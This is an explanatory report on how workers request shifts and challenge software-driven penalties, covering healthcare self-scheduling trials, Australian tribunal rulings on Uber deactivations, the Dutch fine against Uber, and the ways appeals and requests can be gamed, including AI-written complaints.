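|---|---|---|
| One person may be able to move a private appointment | 4.85 | 4.10 |
| Another ward may be able to help, or colleagues may split the shift | 4.85 | 3.59 |
| Many people want Christmas Eve off, and the team has a rule for holidays | 5.51 | 4.15 |
| Too many people want to go on a company outing | 4.49 | 4.44 |
| Average | 4.92 | 4.07 |

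Participants also expected the first process to be better for team spirit, rating it 4.60 against 3.76. The paper's abstract reports benefits on every measure, but the experiment found no overall effect on mood or psychological needs such as autonomy. Those improved only in the situation where another ward might help.

When the clash had no good solution, involving colleagues made almost no difference to how fair the process seemed. It helped most when colleagues had a way to resolve the clash, such as spare staff on the next ward or a rule that whoever works at Christmas gets New Year's Day off, but the software in the comparison had neither. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from a better chance of a good outcome rather than from having a say. A fairer test would give the software the same holiday rule and a list of who was free on other wards.

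Other evidence suggests that outcomes matter a great deal. Bieri, Matt and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness In Healthcare E-Rostering*, analysed data from 185 healthcare workers. When people wrote the rotas, job satisfaction depended more on whether workers thought the process was fair, but with electronic rostering it depended more on whether they thought the result was fair. Gerlach and colleagues heard about a Swiss hospital where letting staff schedule themselves did not raise satisfaction, because the unpopular shifts often still went to the same people.

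The participants in those Swiss discussions, none of whom had used AI scheduling, hoped it would share out shifts more evenly. They still wanted a person to have the final say, since software can't tell how exhausted somebody is.

### Nine months with a request system

*Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) reports a 2019 trial of a request system with real rotas in one unit of a German retirement community. The unit had about 15 staff and, according to its managers, no major conflicts. Staff used an app on a shared tablet to ask for a morning, an afternoon or a whole day off. They could make three requests a month and mark one as a priority. The app had no space for reasons, but it showed people what their colleagues had asked for and told them if their requests clashed.

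After two monthly rounds of planning, the researchers raised the limit to five wishes and removed the priority button, because staff said that all their wishes were usually important. Staff in the unit made 105 wishes during the trial, or 74 excluding November, when a new unit leader let some of them bypass the limit. With five wishes each, 15 people could have made 74 in a single month. Five people made none, and one made 26, which was more than the combined total of ten of her colleagues.

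Her colleagues didn't seem to resent this, and one admired how well she planned ahead. The bigger problem was that others asked for too little. One woman saw her partner only every second weekend but made a single wish in nine months. She didn't think her colleagues would object, but said she was "too proud" to ask for time off to visit a Christmas market. Another worked on her birthday because she had already swapped a different weekend and didn't dare to ask again. The unit leader was shocked and started a birthday calendar.

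Staff also felt pressure to give reasons. Some people also entered their wishes in the old paper notebook, which was still available, so that they could explain them. One did so even though she thought her reasons were nobody else's business. Another had seen her colleagues do it and hoped her wish would get noticed. Once enough people give reasons, a wish without one can look unimportant.

The nurse who guarded her privacy also chose which reasons to give. She would mention a birthday but not a concert, because somebody's medical appointment might take priority over a concert. This is strategic but not dishonest. The published interviews contain no clear case of anyone inventing or exaggerating a need. The first unit leader said he would wonder about a hypothetical colleague who went to the doctor twenty times a month.

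The possibility that staff would stay away put a more worrying kind of pressure on managers. The new unit leader thought every wish should be granted, partly because some people who don't get their time off "just don't show up". *Nurse rostering* (Booker, Mills and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 24 nurses who wrote rotas at three Australian hospitals, where managers granted between half and nearly all requests. One manager there also tried to grant them all, because otherwise staff "will not turn up anyway". A manager who gives in to this pressure will tend to leave the unpopular shifts to the people she can rely on.

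Nobody in the German trial used the app's tool for resolving clashes. Staff looked at which days colleagues had requested and chose different days, or borrowed someone from another unit. At Christmas and New Year they followed their usual rule that nobody gets both holidays off. One nurse insisted on the rule even when three people wanted to work a New Year's Day shift that needed only two, because sending one home would have given that person both holidays off.

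They resolved every clash except one, over a staff trip to the Oktoberfest. The general manager gave one place to the unit leader, who was about to change jobs, and drew lots between two nurses for another, but the winner called in sick on the day of the trip.

These results come from a small, friendly team that could always go back to the notebook. Most people used far fewer wishes than they had, so the trial also doesn't show how they would behave if wishes were scarce. Larger teams may find it harder to cooperate. Uhde and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which more than 70 hospital nurses filled in almost the whole rota themselves. The nurses eventually left gaps and stopped resolving clashes, and the head nurse returned to the old system. *Redesigning a general surgery foundation doctor rota to improve shift equity* cites a systematic review in which self-rostering gave healthcare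 staff a better work–life balance, but also made rotas less fair and led to more requests for changes and more overtime.

### Asking everyone in advance

If shy workers don't make requests, an employer can ask everybody what they want before writing the rota. *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that the researchers built for this and tested with 25 shift workers, 20 of them in shops, restaurants or fast food. In earlier interviews, they had found that workers who knew their manager well could mention what they wanted, while others never met the person who wrote their rota. "My schedule is usually just handed to me," one worker in the test said.

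Workers first rated how much they cared about features of a schedule, such as total hours or working only on weekdays. They then chose between pairs of imaginary schedules, and the software estimated from their choices how much each feature mattered to them. They did the same for the rules a manager should use to share out shifts, this time choosing between imaginary colleagues.

The resulting models correctly predicted 84% of choices about fairness but only 56% of choices about schedules, where guessing would get 50%. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers thought the estimated schedule preferences described them better than their own first ratings. One first said that total hours mattered most, then realised she cared more about free weekends. People can therefore give misleading answers about their preferences without meaning to. But a model that gets 44% of schedule choices wrong should not replace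 letting workers request changes.

These workers also judged fairness differently from the German healthcare workers. They gave the most weight to whether a colleague was reliable and worked well, then to need, and the least to seniority, though need gained some weight after they compared particular cases. The difference may come from what each group was sharing out. The German stories were about who could have a day off, whereas for hourly workers in a shop, more shifts mean more pay, so it may seem natural that good workers should get them.

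The researchers also interviewed three fast-food managers, who wrote their rotas by hand. All three liked the idea of taking turns, so that the same people wouldn't always get their preferred shifts. Nobody used the workers' models to run a real workplace, so it is unknown whether they would have improved anyone's schedule.

### Four ways to handle requests

An employer can ask staff to rank their wishes, ask for reasons, let people swap, or give everyone a limited budget of priority requests.

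| Design | Privacy | Fairness to colleagues | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked wishes | Good | Shows what each person wants most, but not who needs it most | Depends on how the software uses the rankings |
| Requests with reasons | Poor | Can favour need, but also people who argue well | Hard to check |
| Swaps by mutual consent | Fairly good | Both people agree, but popular staff find partners more easily | Little reason to mislead the software |
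| Limited budget | Good | Same number for everyone, whatever their needs | Good if requests are scarce and people can save them |

Staff who rank their preferred days off can benefit from hiding what they want. Suppose a nurse, Marta, most wants Christmas Eve off, then 27 December. Six nurses put Christmas Eve first, and the ward can spare three. If the software grants as many first choices as it can before considering second choices, Marta may get neither day, because others who put the 27th first will already have taken it. She might do better to put the 27th first. Some allocation rules remove this incentive, but staff would have to understand and trust them.

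When workers give reasons, a manager can put need first, as the German participants wanted. But she can't easily check whether a wedding is real, and demanding the invitation would be even more intrusive than asking for a reason. People who can't comfortably explain themselves, such as someone having fertility treatment, may lose out to colleagues with less pressing reasons. After their trial, Uhde and colleagues advised against detailed written reasons and suggested optional labels such as "time for myself". These labels protect privacy but don't show who needs the day most. For serious needs, it would be better to let staff confide in one person, who tells the others only that the request has priority.

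Workers who swap shifts don't have to justify the change through the software, and only the colleagues they ask need to know the reason. But a nurse in the 2020 interviews said that people are more willing to swap with someone they like, and that she would never again swap with a colleague who flatly refused to help her after she had helped him. So some people will agree to swaps they don't want. An online board where staff can offer shifts to the whole team would reduce this pressure and help newcomers with few friends.

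Swaps and requests can also harm people who had no part in them. Two nurses might agree to a swap that leaves a shift without a leader, or gives one of them a late shift followed by an early one. Software can check for these problems immediately, but managers must be willing to refuse the change. One of the Australian managers worried about tired staff but still accepted the shifts they asked for, saying "if that is what they requested then so be it". A nurse's request isn't a good enough reason to approve tiring shifts, because a tired nurse might give a patient the wrong drug.

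A budget of wishes encourages staff to be honest about what matters to them, because a wish used for a haircut can't be used for a wedding. This works only if they can save unused wishes. If wishes expire each month, staff may as well use their last one on a day they hardly care about, and a colleague may lose a day that matters more. Equal budgets are also hard on people with greater needs. Three wishes may be plenty for one nurse but far too few for another who is raising two children alone.

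A combination would avoid most of these problems. Everyone could have a modest budget for ordinary wishes, without having to give reasons, and a confidential way to ask for more because of illness or caring duties. If two ordinary wishes clash and the colleagues can't agree, the ward can draw lots, as Uhde and colleagues suggested in 2020. Staff could still swap shifts after the rota comes out, as long as the software checks that the new rota is safe.

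Employers can also reduce the need for requests by publishing rotas earlier. The retirement community aimed to release its rota only two weeks ahead, because its funding for a resident stopped the day the resident died or moved out, and it didn't want to pay for staff it no longer needed. Its workers complained that this made it hard to book doctor's appointments. With more notice, they could have booked them on days they already had off.

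## What happens when workers challenge a penalty or dismissal decided by software?

A nurse who doesn't get her Saturday off still earns a day's pay, but a driver whose app stops offering him trips immediately stops earning and has to persuade the company to let him back. When ride-hailing and delivery companies block a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, they call it deactivation. In *Fired by an App* (2023), a survey of drivers in California, 81% said the work was their main income, so for many of them a permanent deactivation amounts to a dismissal.

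Reversing a penalty or dismissal does not leave a colleague with a worse shift. When a driver challenges one, he is nearly always appealing on the grounds that he didn't do what the company thinks he did, but the company holds most of the evidence.

### A driver in Perth

In Australia, drivers and couriers can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, to overturn an unfair deactivation. The Commission's *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025) describes one case in detail. Warraich had driven for Uber since March 2021. Five riders complained about him between December 2022 and May 2025, but Uber never showed him the complaints. It sent him general messages instead, some of which didn't match the complaints. When a rider accused him of sexist comments in June 2023, Uber blocked his account for two days, then restored it and recommended a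 guide to the law on racial discrimination. When he denied a fourth complaint in April 2025, Uber replied that it had heard both sides and considered the matter resolved.

The fifth complaint cost him the work.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | A rider says Warraich drove off after seeing the rider's ethnicity. Uber removes his access, in a message that begins "Hi Ali". |
| 27 May | An Uber employee phones him, and he denies doing anything wrong. |
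| 30 May | Uber warns that it may deactivate him for repeated discrimination. He has seven days to reply and two days to ask for a discussion. He replies at once, saying that riders can invent complaints to get refunds and that his family has no other income. |
| 4 June | In a second call, an employee tells him that Uber's privacy policy rules out giving more details. |
| 7 June | Uber makes the deactivation final. |
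| 4 September | The commission hears the case. |
| 6 November | The commission finds the deactivation unfair and orders Uber to reactivate him. |

Warraich first read the complaints during the tribunal proceedings. According to Uber, unnamed employees had considered his reply, checked whether three of the riders had a history of complaining in bad faith, and decided not to enquire further. Uber's only witness was a manager who had taken no part in that review, and the commissioner gave her evidence little or no weight. The commissioner accepted Warraich's account of all five incidents because Uber had offered nothing against it except the complaints themselves.

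Riders' complaints prompted this decision and Uber says its staff made it, so it may not have been automated at all. The case still shows how little a human review can help someone who doesn't know what he is accused of.

Uber also treated the earlier complaints as a pattern, although nobody had established that any of them was true. Suppose one rider in 5,000 makes a false complaint of discrimination. A driver who completes 15,000 trips will receive three false complaints on average, so a limit of three would remove many innocent drivers just because they had worked a long time. Complaints from unrelated riders are still some evidence, since a driver who discriminates should receive them faster. A fair reviewer would therefore compare the number of complaints with the number of trips.

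### Guessing at the accusation

The courier in the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) had even less information to work with. In July 2025, a woman reported that her Uber Eats courier had asked at 1 a.m. whether she was alone, and had wanted to add her on Snapchat. Uber suspended Khan. Before anyone had spoken to him, it also told her that it would not tolerate such behaviour and refunded her payment.

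An employee then phoned Khan, who asked which delivery the complaint was about. The employee would give only the date, and wouldn't say whether the customer was a woman when Khan asked. So Khan guessed, and talked about a customer, apparently a man, who had seemed drunk. He told much the same story in his written reply and in a second call, so he may have defended himself over the wrong delivery every time he had a chance to respond.

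Uber restored his account just after midnight on 20 July, suspended it again that afternoon, and made the deactivation final on 29 July. The following January, the commission found the deactivation unfair and ordered Uber to reactivate him and pay him for the work he had lost.

The accusation was serious, and it was the second of its kind. In August 2024 another customer had reported that Khan offered money for a kiss and refused to leave. The company would have failed its customers by ignoring two such reports. But a reviewer could have tested them better without giving Khan any more information. Reading the woman's complaint beside his answer, the reviewer might have noticed that he was describing somebody else. The customer in 2024 had mentioned repeated phone calls and a message sent through the app, which a reviewer could look for in the company's records.

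### Lost income

The commission's orders came about five months after each man's final notice. Compensation can make up for lost earnings later, but it doesn't help workers pay rent while they wait. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100*, the state's rule on deactivating ride-hailing drivers, at least lets them use paid sick time they have earned.

A company might also try to avoid paying compensation by reversing its decision early. Uber deactivated another Australian driver, Mohammad Shareef Hotak, in April 2025 after an alleged fight with passengers. According to Motro and Setter, Hotak said the passengers had assaulted him when he asked them to stop using drugs in his car. Uber reactivated him after he filed a claim, then cited the reactivation to oppose any further remedy. The Fair Work Commission still ordered the company to restore his lost pay (*Mohammad Shareef Hotak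 v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd*, 2025). Without such orders, a company could reactivate any driver who filed a claim and never pay for the weeks it had stopped them from working.

Somebody then has to estimate what the driver would have earned. Washington bases the figure on his earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. Nagaraj Rao and Monroy-Hernández (2025) built a tool called FareShare with the state's largest drivers' union to calculate it. A driver who earned $9,600 in those weeks averaged $800 a week, so 111 days off the app would cost him about $12,700. That estimate is too low if he was ill for a month of the 12 weeks, and too high if it ignores the petrol he didn't have to buy or what he earned from another app.

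FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary of another Australian case, reports that Uber argued a driver had lost no income because he had also worked for its rival Didi. The commission awarded him A$10,609.53 for about eight months.

### The fine of €825 million

Software had a much clearer role in the decisions that led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which covers events from 2018 to 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

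Uber's systems tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling, who saw the Dutch regulator's decision, reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the systems temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The regulator found that the software also suspended drivers with low ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

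The Dutch authority found no human review, so it did not have to judge how thorough one must be. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. A company whose staff glanced at each flag before approving it might have had a better defence, though perhaps still a weak one.

Uber denies that software ever permanently deactivated a driver by itself, and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and open to dispute by drivers. It also considers the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them, but this overstates the amount per affected driver, because the count covers only one year of the period and excludes all suspensions for suspected fraud. The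 authority based the fine on the company's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the 4% maximum.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. No court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for damages.

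Uber's point that drivers could appeal has some merit when a suspension lasts an hour, though few people will spend an afternoon disputing the loss of an afternoon's work. If software wrongly suspends 1,000 drivers for a day and each loses $100, they lose $100,000 in total, yet the company may receive few complaints. The need to check short suspensions beforehand is therefore greater than each driver's small loss suggests. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first.

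### The Houston teachers

In an earlier American case, teachers had no way to check the evidence used against them. When the Houston school district ended some teachers' contracts, it used scores from EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its formula and code as trade secrets.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected most of their claims but let them proceed with the claim that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a public employer takes away a protected job. The district admitted that the scores could contain mistakes. It had also told teachers that it would not correct a mistake promptly, because SAS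 would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's score. Correcting Ines's timetable raised the same difficulty, but the teachers risked losing their jobs rather than being given a dull project.

The court did not find the scores inaccurate or order SAS to reveal its formula. It reasoned that the company could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. That seems a fair answer to any employer who says its supplier won't allow an explanation, since the employer chose the supplier.

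The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to end a teacher's contract based on such scores if the teacher had no way to verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Uber's drivers could not have brought the same claim, because the constitutional right protects people against the government, not against private companies.

### How often drivers win

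In 2021, Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers the right to challenge deactivations before an arbitrator, under the first law of its kind in the United States. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) covers about 1,400 cases from July 2021 to January 2023. About 80% of the drivers who had help from the Drivers Union got their accounts back, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Half of those who succeeded waited more than 111 days.

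Like the success rate of rescoring requests in Texas, this figure is not an error rate, since drivers with good cases have more reason to seek help. The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* also describes a backlog of drivers who had lost their accounts before the law took effect. At first, background checks caused the most unwarranted deactivations, for instance when a driver's record showed an accident that was not his fault. Documents can settle a dispute like that, but they rarely show whether a driver insulted a passenger.

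A worker's successful challenge doesn't prove that the company made a mistake. Michael Kaine, writing for the Australian transport workers' union, says that Uber has reactivated many drivers to avoid closer scrutiny. A company might also reasonably decide that a doubtful case isn't worth a lawyer's time.

The Seattle cases also don't show what share of all deactivated drivers got their accounts back, because there is no total number of deactivations to compare them with. If the union won 80% of 1,400 cases, 1,120 drivers got their accounts back. That would be 56% of deactivated drivers if the companies deactivated 2,000 in that period, but less than 6% if they deactivated 20,000. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* now tells delivery apps and similar companies to report their deactivations, reinstatements and challenges to the city, which would provide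 the total for those companies' workers.

Figures from campaigners and companies don't fill the gap. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 deactivated drivers across the United States and called the appeals process broken, but a survey of people who lost their accounts can't show how many others kept theirs. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, Uber said that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers had been permanently deactivated in half a year. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions, and a large share of the deactivations it counts could still be mistaken.

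### The case for acting fast and saying little

*Deactivation with and without Representation* notes that companies defend quick deactivations mainly as a way to protect customers. Some drivers do deserve to be removed. According to case summaries by FairWorkMate, in 2026 the Australian commission dismissed a claim from a driver whom two riders had accused of demanding payment outside the app. It also dismissed one from a driver who had completed more than 16,000 trips before Uber acted on reports of substance abuse.

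If a passenger reports at 11 p.m. that her driver is drunk, the company can't wait for a hearing before it acts. Suppose only one such report in 20 is true. Suspending all 20 drivers for the night costs 19 sober people their earnings, but letting them all keep driving leaves a drunk driver on the road. Most people would choose to suspend them. The danger justifies acting on weak evidence, but there is also good reason to pay the 19 sober drivers, since they lost a night's income to keep other people safe.

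Suspension with pay also gives the company a reason to review cases quickly. If it suspends 100 drivers who earn $150 a day, a three-day review costs $45,000 in pay and a 30-day review costs $450,000. Some of that money will go to drivers who cheated. The company could avoid this by paying drivers only after it clears them, but innocent drivers would then go without the money until the review ended. It would be better to pay at once, minus typical running costs, and reclaim the money from anyone found to have cheated. The company won't always get it back. Uber could afford this, but a small courier firm might struggle to.

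Fraud is usually less urgent than violence. When software suspects a driver of taking detours, the company can withhold the disputed part of the fare or refund the passenger, and let the driver keep working while someone reviews the route. Fair Work Center's *Deactivation resources* explains that Seattle requires delivery apps to give workers a specific reason and 14 days' notice before deactivating them. Workers can ask for proof, and a company that cannot justify the deactivation has to reinstate them with back pay. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for most disputes about performance, but it would be reckless after a credible report of assault.

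The worry about secrecy is harder to answer. If a company explains exactly how it catches cheats, drivers who cheat will learn to stay just below the limit. But it can usually tell a driver what it thinks he did without revealing how it noticed. For example, it might give him the date and route of a trip and say that he drove 14 kilometres when the trip should have been 9. An honest driver can then reply that the police had closed the bridge, without needing to know that the software flags a driver after three trips that are 40% too long.

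This works less well when the evidence comes from a frightened customer. If Uber had told Khan which delivery the woman complained about, he would have known her address. A neutral reviewer could instead read the full complaint, question the customer and the driver separately, and check the app's records. The driver would have to trust someone who had seen evidence that he hadn't, so the reviewer shouldn't depend on the company for future work. The reviewer may still miss an explanation that only the driver could give, so they should tell him as much as the customer's safety allows.

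Washington State, by contrast, excludes the most serious accusations from its appeals process. The Washington Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* explains that drivers can generally appeal if they lose access for three days or more, and that the Drivers Union represents them. But GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that Uber's agreement with the state, which covers about 35,000 drivers, excludes deactivations for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination, and driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The union's president nevertheless welcomed the deal and said that drivers who had faced unwarranted deactivations led the negotiations, according to a department press release.

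The exclusions spare customers from reliving an assault before a panel. But they depend on what the company accuses the driver of, and an appeal is supposed to test whether that accusation is true. Uber accused Warraich of discrimination, Khan of sexual misconduct and Hotak of a physical altercation. All three won in Australia, but probably none of them could have appealed under the Washington agreement.

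## How can requests be gamed, and what limits it?

People game a system when they get a better outcome by exploiting its rules or giving misleading information, without becoming more deserving of that outcome, given the system's purpose. For example, a company that tells drivers how it detects fraud may teach some of them to avoid detection, and a lecturer who grants every extension may teach students what to say to get one.

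People can game requests by stating facts that nobody can easily check, by asking so often that reviewers give in, by seeking a second opinion in the hope of better luck, or by learning a rule and satisfying it only superficially. A remedy for one may not prevent another. For instance, limiting the number of requests won't stop someone from lying in a single request.

### Facts that are hard to check

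The friends who falsely told CATME they were free only after midnight were hard to catch, because a lecturer can't check when 120 students are really free. Requiring documents offers less protection against false claims than it used to. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, report that some people in Brazil tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The authorities responded with AI tools to detect the fakes.

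Checking every claim would be slow and intrusive, but a decision-maker can check a random sample. Suppose an extra week for an essay is worth 10 points to a student, and a student caught lying to get it loses 40 points. If the lecturer checks a share *a* of all claims, a lie is worth 10(1 − *a*) − 40*a* points on average, or 10 − 50*a*. Students who lie therefore lose points on average once the lecturer checks more than one claim in five. With a penalty of only 10 points, the lecturer would have to check more than half. If liars lost only the extension, she would have to check every claim.

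With heavy penalties, fewer claims need to be checked, but honest people who lack evidence can be punished too. If the lecturer checks 100 honest claims and five of the students can't produce any evidence, she may punish those five even though they told the truth. She can avoid this by punishing only proven lies, but some liars will then go unpunished. For small requests, removing the reason to lie is easier, for example by giving every student two extra days a term without asking for an explanation.

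### Asking until somebody gives in

People with unfounded requests can keep asking until a reviewer makes a mistake. If a different reviewer decides afresh each time, and each wrongly grants 10% of unfounded requests, someone with no case has a 27% chance of winning at least once in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) describes people sending dozens of letters to an employment tribunal.

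A decision-maker can limit each person to one request per decision, but should allow another if new evidence appears. Warraich, the Perth driver, saw the complaints against him only after his case reached the tribunal, so under a strict limit at Uber he would have used his one request before he knew what to answer. Showing each reviewer the earlier refusals would also stop people from trying different reviewers until one agrees, but a reviewer who knows what a colleague decided may repeat the colleague's mistake.

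Reviewers can also be overwhelmed by many people, even if each person makes only one request. If requests double and staffing stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each one, and in their hurry they may approve weak claims or reject good ones. Until recently, the effort of writing a long appeal limited the number of requests, but an AI system can now write one in minutes.

### Appeals written with AI

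The Guardian reported in November 2026 on what people in British public services call "AI clog". According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, an organisation of local government lawyers said that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and that the longest it knew of was about 200 pages. The number of requests has not always risen as much. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

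Schmitz and colleagues searched for surges in demand on government services in 12 countries and kept only those that officials or a reputable outside source had linked to AI. Of the 84 cases, 90% involved longer or more complex requests and 60% involved more requests. In most cases, people used AI to write the text and did everything else themselves. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

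A limit on the number of requests doesn't prevent someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. Some British bodies have started to limit the length of complaints or to require a fixed template. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a note by the law firm CMS, suggests similar measures and adds that organisations commonly have to answer only the points that matter to the dispute. These measures seem sensible, but a rigid form can exclude the kind of unexpected fact that makes appeals useful, such as Ines's duties on Mondays. A form could ask what went wrong, what the person wants and what evidence she has, and leave one open box for anything else.

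Most people who send these letters probably aren't gaming anything. Schmitz and colleagues found that ordinary users acting in good faith accounted for most of their cases. Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* describes a deputy head who received a 58-page complaint about exams and couldn't work out what the parent wanted. Nearly all the school leaders interviewed said their schools had not upheld AI-written complaints. But the schools were judging complaints about themselves, and a parent with a real grievance may bury it under bad legal arguments that a chatbot suggested. The head of a special school in Norwich said AI had helped parents with low literacy explain their concerns.

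In a 2026 survey by the law firm Browne Jacobson, 72% of school leaders wanted the law to define "vexatious" complaints. A definition based on repetition would catch people who keep sending the same complaint, but one based on length or tone would also catch parents who complained in good faith and relied on a chatbot to make their letter sound formal.

It is also unclear how much of the increase AI has caused. The OIA, which reviews unresolved student complaints in England and Wales, received 4,234 complaints in 2025, 17% more than the year before. But complaints also rose from 1,517 in 2016 to 2,850 in 2022, and almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT was released. Complaints rose sharply from July 2025, and the OIA found no change in what students were complaining about that would explain it.

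Applications to courts have risen more steeply. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) examines cases in which people ask an English or Welsh court to decide whether a public body acted lawfully. There were 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. If the second half is the same, the year's total will be 44% higher than in 2025. (Guy and Tomlinson put the increase at 36%, apparently because they divided it by the average of the two years.) The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson are more cautious, and would expect AI to affect judicial review less than complaint systems that are cheap or free to use.

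Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that judges have warned about AI's effect on claims against employers too. But EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges describe the evidence as anecdotal. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role in it.

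In Shavell's model, the trouble of appealing discourages people with weak cases, so a tool that removes that trouble would let more weak appeals through. A fee or refundable deposit could discourage them instead, but not everyone with a good case can afford one. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that public bodies may recreate the old obstacles without thinking through whom they exclude, and recommends looking for solutions that help many people at once. For example, if 300 people complain about the same rule, an agency could decide the issue once and apply the answer to all of them.

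Governments introduced their own AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. A tool that groups similar complaints or finds the actual request in a long letter could save reviewers a lot of time. But its summary might omit a crucial fact, so a reviewer should read the original before refusing a request.

### A second mark that can only help

A person can also gain from an appeal without lying or pestering anyone. Texas, for example, lets a rescored test mark go up but not down. Suppose two examiners mark the same essay independently, and each gives the mark it deserves on average but sometimes marks too high or too low. If only the higher mark counts, a student who appeals gains on average, even though neither examiner is biased.

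The higher of two marks equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is neither too high nor too low in the long run, so the whole gain comes from the gap. The difference between the marks also follows a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*√2. Ignoring its sign, this difference averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, or 2*s*/√π. The average gain is half of that, *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*.

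If *s* is 5 marks, the average gain is about 2.8 marks across all essays, including those with an unlucky first mark. An essay whose first mark was exactly right still gains about 2 marks on average, because a lower second mark doesn't count. If students could keep the best of five markings, they would on average end up about 5.8 marks above what they deserved.

The effect on passing can be large. If the pass mark is 70, a student whose essay deserves 68 has a 34% chance of passing with one marking and a 57% chance with the higher of two. But one-way review also protects students who deserve to pass. For a student whose essay deserves 72, the second marking raises the chance of passing from 66% to 88%. An examiner who thinks it much worse to fail a good student than to pass a weak one might accept that trade-off, as long as all students can ask for a review.

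These figures hold if the examiners' errors are independent. If the second examiner can see the first mark and stays close to it, students gain less from luck, but the review also corrects fewer mistakes.

Letting marks fall as well as rise may not remove the average gain from second marks, because students choose whether to ask and some have a good idea of what their work deserves. If only those with unlucky first marks ask, the others keep their lucky ones, and the class average still rises. The gain disappears if every student asks and the second mark replaces the first.

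| Rule for the second mark | Average gain if everyone asks | Average gain if only students with unlucky first marks ask |
|---|---|---|
| The higher mark counts | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| The new mark replaces the old one | 0 | 2.0 |
| The average of the two counts | 0 | 1.0 |

The table shows gains across the whole class when *s* is 5. In the right-hand column, the students who ask are only correcting unlucky marks, so calling them cheats would be harsh. The remaining unfairness comes from lucky marks that nobody challenges. Random checks would find some of those.

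Letting marks fall also deters cautious students. Suppose a student gets 71 for an essay that deserves 76, and the pass mark is 70. She can expect to gain 5 marks from a re-mark, but has a 12% chance of failing. If she would lose her place on the course by failing, she may well not ask. The risk therefore deters students just above the pass mark, however strong their case, but hardly deters those who have already failed, such as a student with 64. Counting the average of the two marks reduces the first student's chance of failing to about 8%, but also halves her expected gain.

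### Learning the rule and meeting it on paper

An explanation of a decision can help a person to challenge a mistake or to look better than she is. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because children from such homes tend to do well. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody will read.

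Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which equals 1 for people it accepts and 0 for people it rejects. A person with features *x* can then change them to *x*′ at a cost of *c*(*x*, *x*′). If acceptance is worth *B* to her, she chooses the *x*′ that maximises *B* × *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′). In other words, she makes the cheapest change that gets her accepted, unless it costs more than acceptance is worth. (The original uses −1 and 1, which changes the numbers but not the idea.)

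Suppose a college offers a £1,000 bursary to every applicant whose essay deserves at least 70 marks out of 100. Software scores the essays, and the college explains each score. Coaches learn from the explanations which phrases raise the score, and they charge £95 for each extra mark, though the phrases make the essays no better. Paying is worthwhile for an applicant who needs up to ten more marks, which cost £950, but not for one who needs eleven, which cost £1,045.

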